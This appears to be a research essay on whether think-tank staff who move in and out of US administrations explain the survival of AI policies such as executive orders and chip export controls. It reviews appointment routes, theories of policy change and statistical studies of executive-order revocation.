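# Staff Moves Between Think Tanks and US Administrations and the Continuity of AI Policy

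## How outside experts enter government and what counts as continuity

Only some US policies on artificial intelligence (AI) survive a change of president. One explanation for those that do is that the same people keep returning to government. Experts serve for a few years, leave for a think tank (an outside organisation that researches policy and tries to influence it), and come back when their party wins again and resume the same policies. AI policy is a good field for testing this idea because former think-tank researchers helped write two of its main parts, the executive orders on AI and the export controls on AI chips. The export controls require companies to get a government licence to ship certain chips abroad.

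The personnel hypothesis is the claim that networks of people, more than published analysis, explain which policies persist. A policy may instead last because Congress wrote it into law, companies or allies want it, a crisis revived it, or the new president happens to like it. A published report may also persuade officials who never met its author.

The presidency passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump in 2017, to Joe Biden in 2021, and back to Trump in 2025. His return gave some of his first-term staff the chance to come back.

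### Routes into the executive branch

A new president fills about 4,000 posts by political appointment, and roughly 1,300 of them need the Senate's consent. The government pays these appointees, and they normally leave when the president does, while career officials, the permanent civil servants, normally stay. Appointees are also selected for agreement with the president. Dean Ball, a think-tank researcher, spent part of 2025 in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafting Trump's AI strategy. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he said the president's personnel office wanted to know whether candidates could anticipate Trump's view on a question they had never discussed with him. People who pass such a test are unlikely to arrive as advocates of the previous president's programme.

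Most people seconded to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy, already work in government. The State Department, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency lends an official for a year or two while still paying their salary. Outside experts usually join the NSC as appointees or on loan from a university. How much an NSC post matters depends on the president. Ball recalled that the NSC traditionally outranks OSTP on technology, but that anything "vaguely AI-related" came to him by default after Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the NSC in May 2025.

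Universities and non-profits can lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), in what officials call an IPA assignment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the employee must have held a career post at the home institution for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. After four continuous years, the employee must return to the home institution for at least twelve months. Universities qualify automatically, but a free-standing think tank must show a federal agency that one of its principal functions is research or advice for governments, or for universities concerned with public management.

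The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal personnel office, the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and the side that benefits most should pay the larger share. The same guide lists a ban on taking outside pay for government work, even though the home employer can pay the whole salary under this arrangement. One side can also pay the salary and be reimbursed by the other. When Ben Buchanan went to the White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the newspaper that Biden and Trump had both hired AI experts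 this way.

A special government employee works for the government part-time while keeping an outside job. The U.S. Code limits this work to 130 days in any 365-day period, paid or unpaid, which is about half of an ordinary working year. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) extends the status to anyone the department expects to stay within that limit, and notes that some ethics rules are less strict for these employees. According to the guide *Special Government Employees*, Congress accepted the looser rules because it thought the government could not get the expertise it needed if experts had to give up their private careers. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, held this status.

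In a privately funded fellowship, a foundation or non-profit recruits and trains people and pays them while they work in a government office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme of this type in AI policy. A fellowship gives the person no legal standing inside an agency, so fellowships often overlap with assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), and a fellow in the executive branch may hold both. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained about "influential AI fellows", objecting to how agencies used the IPA.

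Very few of these routes lead directly to a permanent job. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on IPA assignments, and either side can end an assignment at any time. An outsider who wants to sustain a policy for a decade therefore has to join the career service, find allies there, or leave and come back.

### Why think tanks employ officials whose party is out of power

American political appointees lose their jobs when their party loses the White House, and think tanks hire many of them. Defeated ministers in a parliamentary system, by contrast, usually keep their seats and salaries as legislators. The think tank gets someone who knows how an agency works and whom to call there, which also impresses donors, while the former official has a salary, a platform and time. Many senior officials cannot lobby their old agency for a year or more after leaving, but a research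 post rarely conflicts with that ban.

Some think tanks exist largely for this purpose. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's last chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003, while Republicans held the White House. Former Trump officials founded the America First Policy Institute in 2021, within months after Trump left office.

The time people spend out of office may matter most, because a White House job leaves little time to think. Ball said that staff must arrive with ideas "fully baked". He had done most of the research behind the AI Action Plan before he joined, and he estimated that by late April 2025 the draft was already about 75 per cent similar to the text published in July. He also prepared by talking to former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term, so he learned from past officials without anyone rehiring them. This is one person's account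 of an unusually fast document, and staff who spend two years writing a regulation may have more time to develop ideas on the job.

### Four forms a policy can take

How easily a new president can drop a policy depends partly on its legal form. A blog post by the Arizona Public Health Association ranks executive orders as the least durable, followed by regulations and then statutes, the most durable (AzPHA, 2026). The post is about health policy, but the same law applies to AI policy. Agency memoranda belong near the bottom of this ranking.

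An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch, and a successor can revoke it by signing another. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe and trustworthy AI, filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct. Revocation does not reverse what agencies have already done under an order. They may have hired people, opened offices or issued guidance, and someone has to undo each of those separately. Ball observed that agencies carry out the provisions that have deadlines, so even a short-lived order can have lasting effects if its deadlines are short.

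Agency memoranda tell officials how to act but do not bind the public. The most important ones for AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which instructs every other agency on how to buy and use AI systems. A new budget director can replace a memorandum by signing a new one, without public consultation, as happened in April 2025. OMB replaced the Biden administration's guidance rather than simply withdrawing it because Congress had required such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020.

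A regulation binds companies and individuals, and it stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until an agency removes it. Usually the agency must propose the change, take comments, build a record and defend the result in court, which takes months or years. Congress exempted export controls from most of that procedure in 2018, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls and issues export licenses, can publish a rule that takes effect the same day. Congress can also strike down a new regulation under the Congressional Review Act by passing a joint resolution that the president signs or by overriding a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form.

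An administration can also stop enforcing a rule without rescinding it, though the legal effect is unclear. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced by press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that set worldwide licensing tiers for AI chips. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still in force and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, a delay that procedure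 does not explain because the bureau could have acted in a day.

A statute is the hardest kind of policy to undo, because Congress has to pass another one. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act on 1 January 2021, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, as part of a defence bill passed over Trump's veto. A president still controls much of how a statute works in practice. Congress created OSTP by statute in 1976, and no president can abolish it alone, but its staff can change greatly between administrations. Ball had heard that it employed about 150 people under Biden, and he put the number at 25 or 30 when he left in 2025.

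The main AI policies since 2019 are listed below. Two of them, the 2024 national security memorandum and the AI Action Plan, do not fit the four forms. The president signed the memorandum, and a successor can withdraw it as easily as an executive order. The AI Action Plan was a report of recommendations, and Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* has a fuller timeline of the chip rules.

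| Date | Policy | Form | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Feb 2019 | Maintaining American Leadership in AI | Executive order | Trump |
| 3 Dec 2020 | Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government | Executive order | Trump |
| 1 Jan 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | Statute | Trump (veto overridden) |
| 7 Oct 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China | Regulation | Biden |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Regulation | Biden |
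| 30 Oct 2023 | Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI (14110) | Executive order | Biden |
| 28 Mar 2024 | OMB guidance on agency use of AI | Agency memorandum | Biden |
| 24 Oct 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | Presidential memorandum | Biden |
| 15 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Biden |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI | Executive order | Trump |
| 3 Apr 2025 | New OMB guidance on agency use of AI | Agency memorandum | Trump |
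| 23 Jul 2025 | AI Action Plan | Report, with three executive orders | Trump |
| 11 Dec 2025 | National framework to override state AI laws | Executive order | Trump |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 chips to China | Regulation | Trump |
| 2 Jun 2026 | AI Innovation and Security (14409) | Executive order | Trump |
| 29 Sep 2026 | Replacement of the term "artificial intelligence" | Executive order | Trump |
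| 19 Nov 2026 | Controls on remote access to AI chips | Regulation | Trump |

### Text, aim, and office and staff

Policy continuity can mean that a policy's text, its aim, or the office and staff responsible for it survive a change of president. Some of these survive without the others often enough that each needs to be checked separately.

Continuity of text is the easiest kind to verify. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, for example, stayed in force through Biden's whole term. But a word search can mislead, because a provision can keep its substance when its terms change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the September 2026 order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government, and BIS now writes of "super intelligence" chips.

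Continuity of aim is harder to judge, because any two presidents will seem to agree if their aims are described loosely enough. Every president since 2019 has wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, which is too broad an aim to explain anything. The 2022 chip controls had the narrower aim of keeping Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build the most advanced AI. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, which advises on these rules, describes a steady expansion since then, though one that came "in fits and starts". The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chips is an example of that unevenness, and it weakened the original aim without ending it. Pillsbury reports that BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips to China and began judging each application separately, though BIS (2026) attached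 conditions such as independent testing in the United States.

An office and its staff can remain after a policy's text and aim have changed. The Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, with a new emphasis. The survival of such an office does not mean the same people still work there.

### Policies that return in part

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of a policy that disappeared and then partly came back. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including its controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI system. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It restored earlier licence requirements for China and other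 countries of concern and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would leak onward. A little of the text therefore survived, and part of the aim, controlling the third countries through which chips might reach China, returned in a narrower form. BIS issued both rules, but BIS (2026) announced the later one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

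Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is a weaker example of continuity. Biden's revoked order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a sharp turn for the administration. The order reused none of Biden's text, revived his order's aim only for hacking abilities, and moved the lead from the Commerce Department to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

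Both Biden policies returned under the president who had reversed them. A count that stopped in December 2025 would list them as ended, and one that compared only January 2025 with December 2026 would miss the gap in between. The dates of each reversal and return are therefore needed to determine who was in office, and who had already left, when a policy came back.

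## Theories of how staff could keep a policy alive

A policy and a former official may return to government at the same time by coincidence, so the personnel hypothesis needs an account of how the official could have brought the policy back. Political scientists since the 1970s have supplied the parts of four such accounts, mostly in work on other questions. Staff may arrive with finished drafts, know which legal tools exist, or have the trust of people in the other party. Or a think tank may keep a whole team together while its party is out of office.

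The popular version of the hypothesis is the Washington slogan "personnel is policy". The earliest printed use listed in Popik's *Personnel is policy* is a November 1981 newspaper column by M. Stanton Evans, who blamed most of the Reagan administration's problems on neglect of this rule. Reagan's conservative supporters had been out of power for so long that few had the experience for government posts, and they complained that moderates had captured the president. Richard Viguerie, a conservative publisher, said in 1982 that "you can't have Reaganism without Reaganites".

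Viguerie's complaint assumes that staff have an effect of their own and can pull a government away from what its president promised. Two decades later, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the slogan differently. Its paper *Personnel Is Policy* (Moffit 2001) advised George W. Bush to choose appointees for their commitment to his agenda, and held that managerial skill was no substitute. If a president followed this advice perfectly, appointees would only do what the president already wanted, and knowing who they were would not help explain the policy.

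### Drafts that are ready in time

The idea that a finished draft gives its author power comes mainly from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 theory Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Kingdon described three "streams" in government that run mostly independently: the problems that officials recognise, the proposals that experts develop, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. A proposal can reach the government's agenda when the three meet in a short "policy window", which a crisis or a change of administration may open. The people who bring the streams together are policy entrepreneurs, whom Kingdon defined by their willingness to spend time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a later return (quoted in Mintrom 2019).

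Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that an issue can gain attention quickly, but a workable proposal takes a long time to develop because experts have to amend it until others will accept it, a process Kingdon called "softening". Most windows for policy change close before anyone can use them. An expert who has spent years developing a proposal outside government is therefore well placed when officials suddenly need a text within weeks, and the result will probably resemble the expert's draft. Ball's account of the AI Action Plan fits this pattern, since he had researched most of it before he joined the White House.

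Kingdon, though, was explaining how policies start, and applying his theory to their survival takes an extra step. A new president's review of inherited policies can also act as a window. Someone then has to argue for keeping a rule, or offer a revised version that the new team can call its own, and has to be there when the decision is made. Signé reports two later revisions of Kingdon's theory. Herweg and colleagues separated the window in which a proposal takes shape from the window in which officials adopt it. Øvald then argued that the earlier window yields only a commitment, and that different people bargain over the details afterwards. A drafter who leaves between these stages may lose control of the text. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide based on Kingdon, lists a change in key personnel among the things that can close a window.

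Heritage provided an early example in 1981. Its book of proposals for Reagan ran to 1,093 pages even in the condensed version. A co-author of its education chapter told Education Week (1981) that he had seen the material "used line for line" in the administration's initiatives, though he was claiming credit for his own work. Heritage also sent Reagan the résumés of job candidates, including several of the book's contributors. Fourteen of its staff served on transition teams, and one of its vice presidents took a temporary post in the White House personnel office. The book may have persuaded officials, or its contributors may have brought its proposals into government themselves, and it is unclear from this case how much each mattered.

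### Knowing which legal tools exist

An official who has served before knows which legal form will last, which existing statute can support a new rule, and who has to sign the rule. A newcomer with the same aim may choose a form that the next president can easily cancel.

The same knowledge helps people who want to end a policy, so legal skill explains continuity only when the people who have it also want the policy to continue. Scot Faulkner ran personnel for Reagan's 1980 campaign. According to his article, also titled *Personnel is policy*, one team worked out which twelve positions really ran the Commerce Department, so that loyal appointees could fill them first. Another team briefed incoming secretaries on which of Jimmy Carter's regulations and initiatives they could stop or reverse immediately.

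Career officials have more of this knowledge than anyone. In *A Government of Strangers*, the political scientist Hugh Heclo (1977) describes their efforts to keep administration continuous while appointees tried to take control. Brown reports in *Heclo*, a set of notes on the book, that Heclo concluded appointees usually get further by earning civil servants' cooperation than by giving orders. They earn it by building trust and alliances inside and outside the agency. If so, a returning appointee has a head start over a new one, who must build those relationships from scratch in a job that may last two years.

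Both sides in the argument over Bush's appointments in 2000 thought career staff would restrain sharp changes in policy. Seth Harris, who had advised Clinton's labor secretary, recommended early and close ties between Bush's appointees and career staff because they would moderate any ideological agenda. Moffit quoted this as a warning and thought presidents already had too few political appointees.

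### Trust between people who disagree

In the 1970s many political scientists believed that "iron triangles" ran much of American policy. Each was a closed alliance of an agency, a congressional committee and an interest group with money at stake. In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, Heclo (1978) argued that this picture was badly incomplete and described looser networks of people who know each other through an issue, move in and out constantly, and have nobody in charge. Members share knowledge but may agree on nothing, and Heclo distinguished these networks from coalitions, whose members act together. On energy policy, for example, specialists in Congress, the executive branch and outside government had a common language for arguing about gas prices but took opposite sides.

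A network of this kind could carry a policy past an election because an incoming official already knows the outgoing one by reputation, takes their calls, reads their files and keeps the parts of the policy that seem competent. Heclo suggested that a president who replaces an official will probably appoint another member of the same network. Carter's first cabinet included almost none of his long-standing backers because, Heclo argued, a secretary of labor or defense needs a good reputation among specialists.

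This argument supports the personnel hypothesis less than it seems to. If the replacement comes from the same network, no particular person is essential, and a policy should survive its author's departure. Heclo also thought that members of a network keep arguments open because they earn a reputation by challenging accepted views, which would preserve the terms of a debate better than any answer to it. His evidence was a set of examples, and he wrote when voters' party ties were weakening. A personnel office that tests candidates for agreement with the president, as Ball described for 2025, is likely to look outside the old network.

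Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international cooperation, described a more tightly knit group, the "epistemic community". Its members are experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. They differ from an interest group because they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. Their influence grows in steps:

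1. A shock or a technical problem leaves leaders unsure what to do.
2. Leaders ask experts, who interpret the problem and narrow the options.
3. Some of the experts take posts in the bureaucracy, where their view becomes part of its routine.

Policy continuity depends on filling an office with people who see a problem the same way, since they will keep giving similar advice. Haas claimed only limited power for these groups. Earlier research had found that scientists' influence on American regulation was slight and short-lived, and he noted that politics tends to decide an issue when the experts are split. G. John Ikenberry, who studied economic planning after the Second World War in the same journal issue, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

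Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea of epistemic communities had hardly developed since 1992, and that most research had looked at groups of scientists in single cases. A single case cannot show what would have happened without the experts. Contributors to Haas's issue had tried to deal with this by comparing one country's policymakers over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Comparing a policy before and after its staff leave uses the same logic.

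### A think tank as a home between administrations

Troy (2012), in *Devaluing the Think Tank*, described some think tanks as "governments-in-waiting" for the party out of power. In theory, officials who leave government together for such a think tank can keep meeting, revise their policy design to keep it current, train younger colleagues, and return to government already knowing how the others work.

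According to UC San Diego's *New book out by Professor Medvetz* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz argues that think tanks get their influence from their ambiguity, because they borrow from universities, government, business and the media without accepting the defined role of any of them. Medvetz (2012), in *Murky Power*, calls them "boundary organizations" that mediate between these worlds. A university would expect a former official to publish for other scholars, and a company would expect a profit, but a think tank can employ the same person to prepare the next administration's policy.

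What a think tank preserves depends on what kind of institution it is. *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (Rich 2004) opens with Lyndon Johnson praising the Brookings Institution in 1966 for "painstaking research" and Newt Gingrich, about to become Speaker of the House, praising Heritage in 1994 for its part in the "war of ideas". An institution of the kind Johnson described would mainly leave behind studies that anybody can use, while one of the kind Gingrich admired would also need its people to keep arguing for its ideas.

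In Paul Sabatier's theory of policy change, think tanks are only one of several kinds of institution that can keep a policy alive. Sabatier (1988), in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, looked at periods of a decade or more, long enough to include a change of president or two. The main actors are "advocacy coalitions" of people in different institutions. According to a definition quoted by Hudson in *Advocacy Coalition Framework*, these people share core beliefs about a policy area and coordinate to a real extent. A coalition can survive losing the White House because it may still have members in Congress, universities or the press. Analysis also matters in the theory because coalitions learn from it. According to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the theory partly because others had not taken technical information seriously enough.

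Some theories treat people and ideas as parts of one system. *Transnational elite knowledge networks* (Parmar, 2018) defines such a network as a system through which people, money and ideas flow, with large foundations paying for much of it. Parmar expected these networks to limit Trump's attempts to remake American foreign policy. *American foundations, think tanks and the liberal international order* (Parmar and Yin, 2021) describes the result as a boundary around "thinkable thought", the options that policymakers will consider. Influence may well work this way, and these theories are a useful reminder to ask who pays. But treating people and ideas together makes it impossible to determine which of the two kept a policy alive.

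### Explanations that do not need the same people

**Published analysis.** Officials can read a report without hiring its author. Parmar and Yin trace how the idea that liberal democracies do not go to war with each other moved from research into government. Michael Doyle of Princeton developed it in articles in the early 1980s with a Ford Foundation grant of more than $400,000. Clinton's administration then used it to justify promoting democracy abroad, and the policy carried over into the Bush years. Doyle had recognised that liberal states readily fight non-democracies, but officials still used his theory to defend intervention. An idea can evidently outlast a president without its author in office, though officials may drop its qualifications. People also helped to spread this idea, including Larry Diamond, a Stanford scholar who promoted it in the 1990s and later served Bush's administration.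 This makes it hard to separate the influence of published work from that of its advocates, a difficulty shared by studies that try to measure the influence of think tanks.

A regulation or statute can last whether or not the people who wrote it still work in government. *Institutions in the Politics of Policy Change* reviews research showing that formal institutions shape what policy entrepreneurs can do, and that past policies influence which conditions count as problems. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in work that Signé also reviews, used the term "policy monopoly" for a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to decisions. Such an arrangement can last for decades and then break when newcomers get in. Legal form still depends partly on staff, because somebody has to choose it. If skilled officials put a policy into a statute to protect it,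 their influence may continue long after they leave.

**Industry, Congress and events.** A policy may last because a company profits from it, a committee chair defends it, or a foreign rival's actions keep justifying it. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote a problem, offer themselves as the solution and pay for the lobbying. Thomas Birkland found that a crisis does not necessarily open a policy window, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Schiff (2024), also described by Signé, found that social media discussion of AI influenced the attention of Congress when it concerned economics, but not when it concerned ethics.

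### The selection objection

When a president who wants tariffs hires advisers who favor them, the tariffs that follow do not show that the advisers caused them. The selection objection applies this reasoning to all appointees and rests on three premises: presidents hire people who already agree with them, as Moffit recommended and Ball experienced in 2025; more than one qualified person is available for the job; and any of those people would have produced much the same policy. If all three are true, the president's wishes explain the return of both the staff and the policy, and the link between staff and policy is only a by-product of those wishes.

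Recent history makes this objection hard to dismiss. Biden, whose administration brought back many of Obama's officials, had been Obama's vice president, and the staff who returned in 2025 did so under the president they had served before. Because both presidents had served in the earlier administrations themselves, comparing staff lists cannot show whether the president's preferences or the staff's mattered.

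The best reply is that different qualified people could have produced different policies. A president may have an aim but no workable design for achieving it. A president who wants to stay ahead of a rival in technology could restrict exports, subsidise domestic industry, admit more foreign engineers, or sell the rival enough equipment to keep it dependent, and some of these policies conflict. The president picks from the options that staff put forward, and Heclo observed that without the specialists the White House has no option papers.

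Haas gives a reason to think this freedom is real. Leaders facing a technical problem often do not know which policy would serve their own interests, and organisations tend to accept the first option that seems good enough. Experts who declare some options unworkable have therefore shaped the choice before the president makes it. Haas argues that even experts hired only to justify a decision already taken may still impose their own views and move the policy towards goals the leader did not intend.

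On this reply, staff have influence over a policy's text and methods, but much less over its aim. The reply also fails if several candidates would have proposed the same design, or if any competent official could have copied it from a published source. A president who dislikes the result can dismiss the designer. Staff are likely to matter most when the aim is vague, the subject is technical, time is short and few people know how to do the work. They matter least when the president has a firm opinion about the means, as presidents often have about tariffs. The objection is also weaker for career officials, because the president did not choose them.

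### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can be easier to tell apart when the staff behind a policy leave but the president and the published analysis stay the same, or when a new president takes over but the staff, usually career officials, remain.

Neither is a clean experiment. Officials often resign because they have already lost the argument, in which case the policy's decline caused their departure. A policy that was weakening before anyone left needs another explanation, so it helps to check the dates. Several explanations also make the same prediction in one column of the table below, and these can be distinguished only by the other column or by the details of what survived.

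| Explanation | Staff leave; president and published analysis stay | Staff stay; president changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff bring finished drafts | Existing text stays, but new versions stop or become cruder | Parts of the old design reappear, perhaps under a new name |
| Staff know the legal tools | Rules stay on the books, but errors and loopholes go unrepaired | Staff move the policy into a form that is harder to cancel |
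| The other party trusts the staff | Support in the other party weakens over time | New appointees consult the staff and keep much of the policy |
| A think tank keeps the team together | The policy weakens, then revives when the team returns | No clear prediction, because the team never left |
| Published analysis persuades | Little changes, because replacements use the same analysis | The policy survives if the new officials find the analysis convincing |
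| Legal form protects the policy | Little changes, whatever the form | Orders and memoranda fall easily; regulations last longer and statutes longest |
| Industry, Congress or events sustain it | Little changes until the outside pressure changes | The same |
| The president already wanted it | Little changes, because the president appoints like-minded replacements | The policy follows the new president's wishes, and staff who resist lose |

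## Statistical studies of which presidential policies last

Judging whether a network of officials saved an AI order depends partly on knowing how often executive orders survive without such help. Political scientists have tracked several thousand orders dating back to the 1930s to see which ones later presidents revoked. Their results apply only loosely to the chip export controls, which are regulations, not executive orders.

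### How survival analysis works

Counting revoked orders is not enough, because some orders have had far more time to be revoked than others. By 2013 an order from 1940 had faced twelve later presidents, and an order from 2012 had faced none. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live, accounts for this by calculating, for each year, the share of orders in force at the start that a president revoked before the year ended. That share is the hazard, the chance that a president revokes an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. The 2012 order counts for the short time researchers have observed it, and they need not guess what happened to it later.

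*Between Two Fires*, a study of orders issued between 1955 and 2013, found an average hazard of 1.1 per cent a year, meaning the chance that a surviving order would end in a given year. At a constant 1.1 per cent, 96 per cent of orders would survive a four-year term and 80 per cent would survive twenty years. In practice the hazard varies, and researchers try to explain why.

### Thrower's study of orders from 1937 to 2013

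In the main study of this kind, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower argued that an executive order's lifespan depends on traits fixed when the president signs it and on political conditions that change afterwards. The fixed traits include whether the other party controlled Congress at the time, whether a recent statute authorised the order, and whether it dealt with foreign policy. The changing conditions include the sitting president's views and popularity, control of Congress, and whether it is an election year. She used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk of revocation without assuming how that risk changes as an order ages.

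Orders lasted longer if the president signed them under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least part of Congress. Thrower argues that such presidents write more moderate orders, which give a successor less to object to. Orders with recent statutory backing and orders on foreign policy also lasted longer. Presidents were more likely to revoke orders by predecessors whose views were far from their own.

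These effect sizes come second-hand from a student's summary of the article, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*. It lists a revocation hazard 20 per cent lower for orders signed under divided government, 30 per cent lower for those with recent statutory authority and 24 per cent lower for those on foreign policy. These reductions are relative to a small baseline. A 30 per cent reduction would lower the hazard from 1.1 to about 0.8 per cent a year, so roughly 94 per cent of orders would survive eight years instead of 92 per cent.

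None of this explains why only one of the two best-known AI orders, Trump's from 2019 and Biden's from 2023, stayed in force under the next president. Trump's lasted and Biden's did not. Democrats held the House of Representatives when Trump signed his order, and Republicans held it when Biden signed his, so divided government should have helped both equally.

### Corrections to the data, and one order from 1986

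Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. By then presidents had revoked roughly 1,600 of about 6,500 orders, or about 25 per cent.

The errors Lowande and Poznansky found in Thrower's data included 20 missing revocations and, more seriously, 65 credited to the wrong president. The misattributions occurred because the data recorded only the year of each revocation, and two presidents hold office in a year like 1993 or 2001. They matter in a study of whether presidents undo their opponents' work. Correcting the errors changed Thrower's results little, but by changing which control variables they included, Lowande and Poznansky could make most of the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best.

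In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 old orders that the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". They make up about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, which implies a total of roughly 1,570. Survival analysis treats them as more than 360 separate decisions, although Reagan made one. Where a Democrat signed the original order, this method also classifies the clearing of old paperwork as a political reversal.

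Excluding the Reagan order leaves about 1,210 revocations and raises the share of orders never revoked from about 75 to about 80 per cent. Thrower had also run her models without that order, and the main effects weakened, though Lowande and Poznansky do not say by how much. The political explanations for revocation are therefore somewhat weaker than the original estimates suggest.

Lowande and Poznansky then examined whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11 per cent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had controlled Congress.

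Their own explanation is that some orders lead to physical actions, such as selling land, moving equipment or assigning staff, which a successor cannot easily reverse by signing a new order. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of these orders and 30 per cent of the rest. The easily reversed group included orders that only set up a task force or ask for recommendations. Most AI orders would presumably belong in that group too, since they mainly tell agencies to plan, report and write guidance.

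Their cases also show that a policy's results can differ greatly from its text. In 2015 Obama ordered local police to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but much of the returned equipment no longer existed. A National Guard unit had blown up some of it in target practice. By contrast, the prison at Guantánamo Bay is still open, although Obama ordered in 2009 that it be closed within a year.

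### Congress, public opinion and the choice to amend

*Between Two Fires* also counted amendments. Of its 2,951 orders, presidents revoked 972, or 33 per cent, and substantially amended 330. In the study's broader count for 1949 to 2013, which includes replacements and smaller changes, presidents altered half of all orders. The 75 per cent of orders that presidents never revoked therefore include many whose text was changed.

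The study tested whether Congress and the public restrain presidents who want to undo earlier orders. The odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower under divided government than when the president's party controlled Congress. They were 83 per cent lower when 46 per cent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 per cent did, and 56 per cent lower in election years. These restraints had less effect on amendments, and the effect of divided government was not significant. When Congress was better able to pass laws, presidents amended more and revoked less, probably because a modest change is less likely to provoke a response.

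Trump in 2017, Biden in 2021 and Trump again in 2025 all took office with their own party in control of both chambers of Congress. According to these estimates, an inherited executive order is most likely to be revoked under those conditions, whoever drafted it.

### The right base rate for a contested order

If presidents leave about three quarters of all orders alone, one AI order's survival tells us little about whether a network protected it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a network was or was not at work. Suppose also that a protected order survives 90 per cent of the time and an unprotected one 75 per cent. Seeing the order survive should raise that person's confidence in the network only from 50 to about 55 per cent. (The 90 per cent is invented for illustration, but no figure above it would change much.)

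The 75 per cent, however, is an average over every kind of order and successor. It includes routine orders that nobody had a reason to revoke, orders that have long since served their purpose, and orders too recent to have faced a president who opposed them. A contested order can be much less likely to last. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a dispute over whether federal contractors must tell workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, and the next three presidents each reversed their predecessor's policy within weeks of taking office: Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001 and Obama in January 2009.

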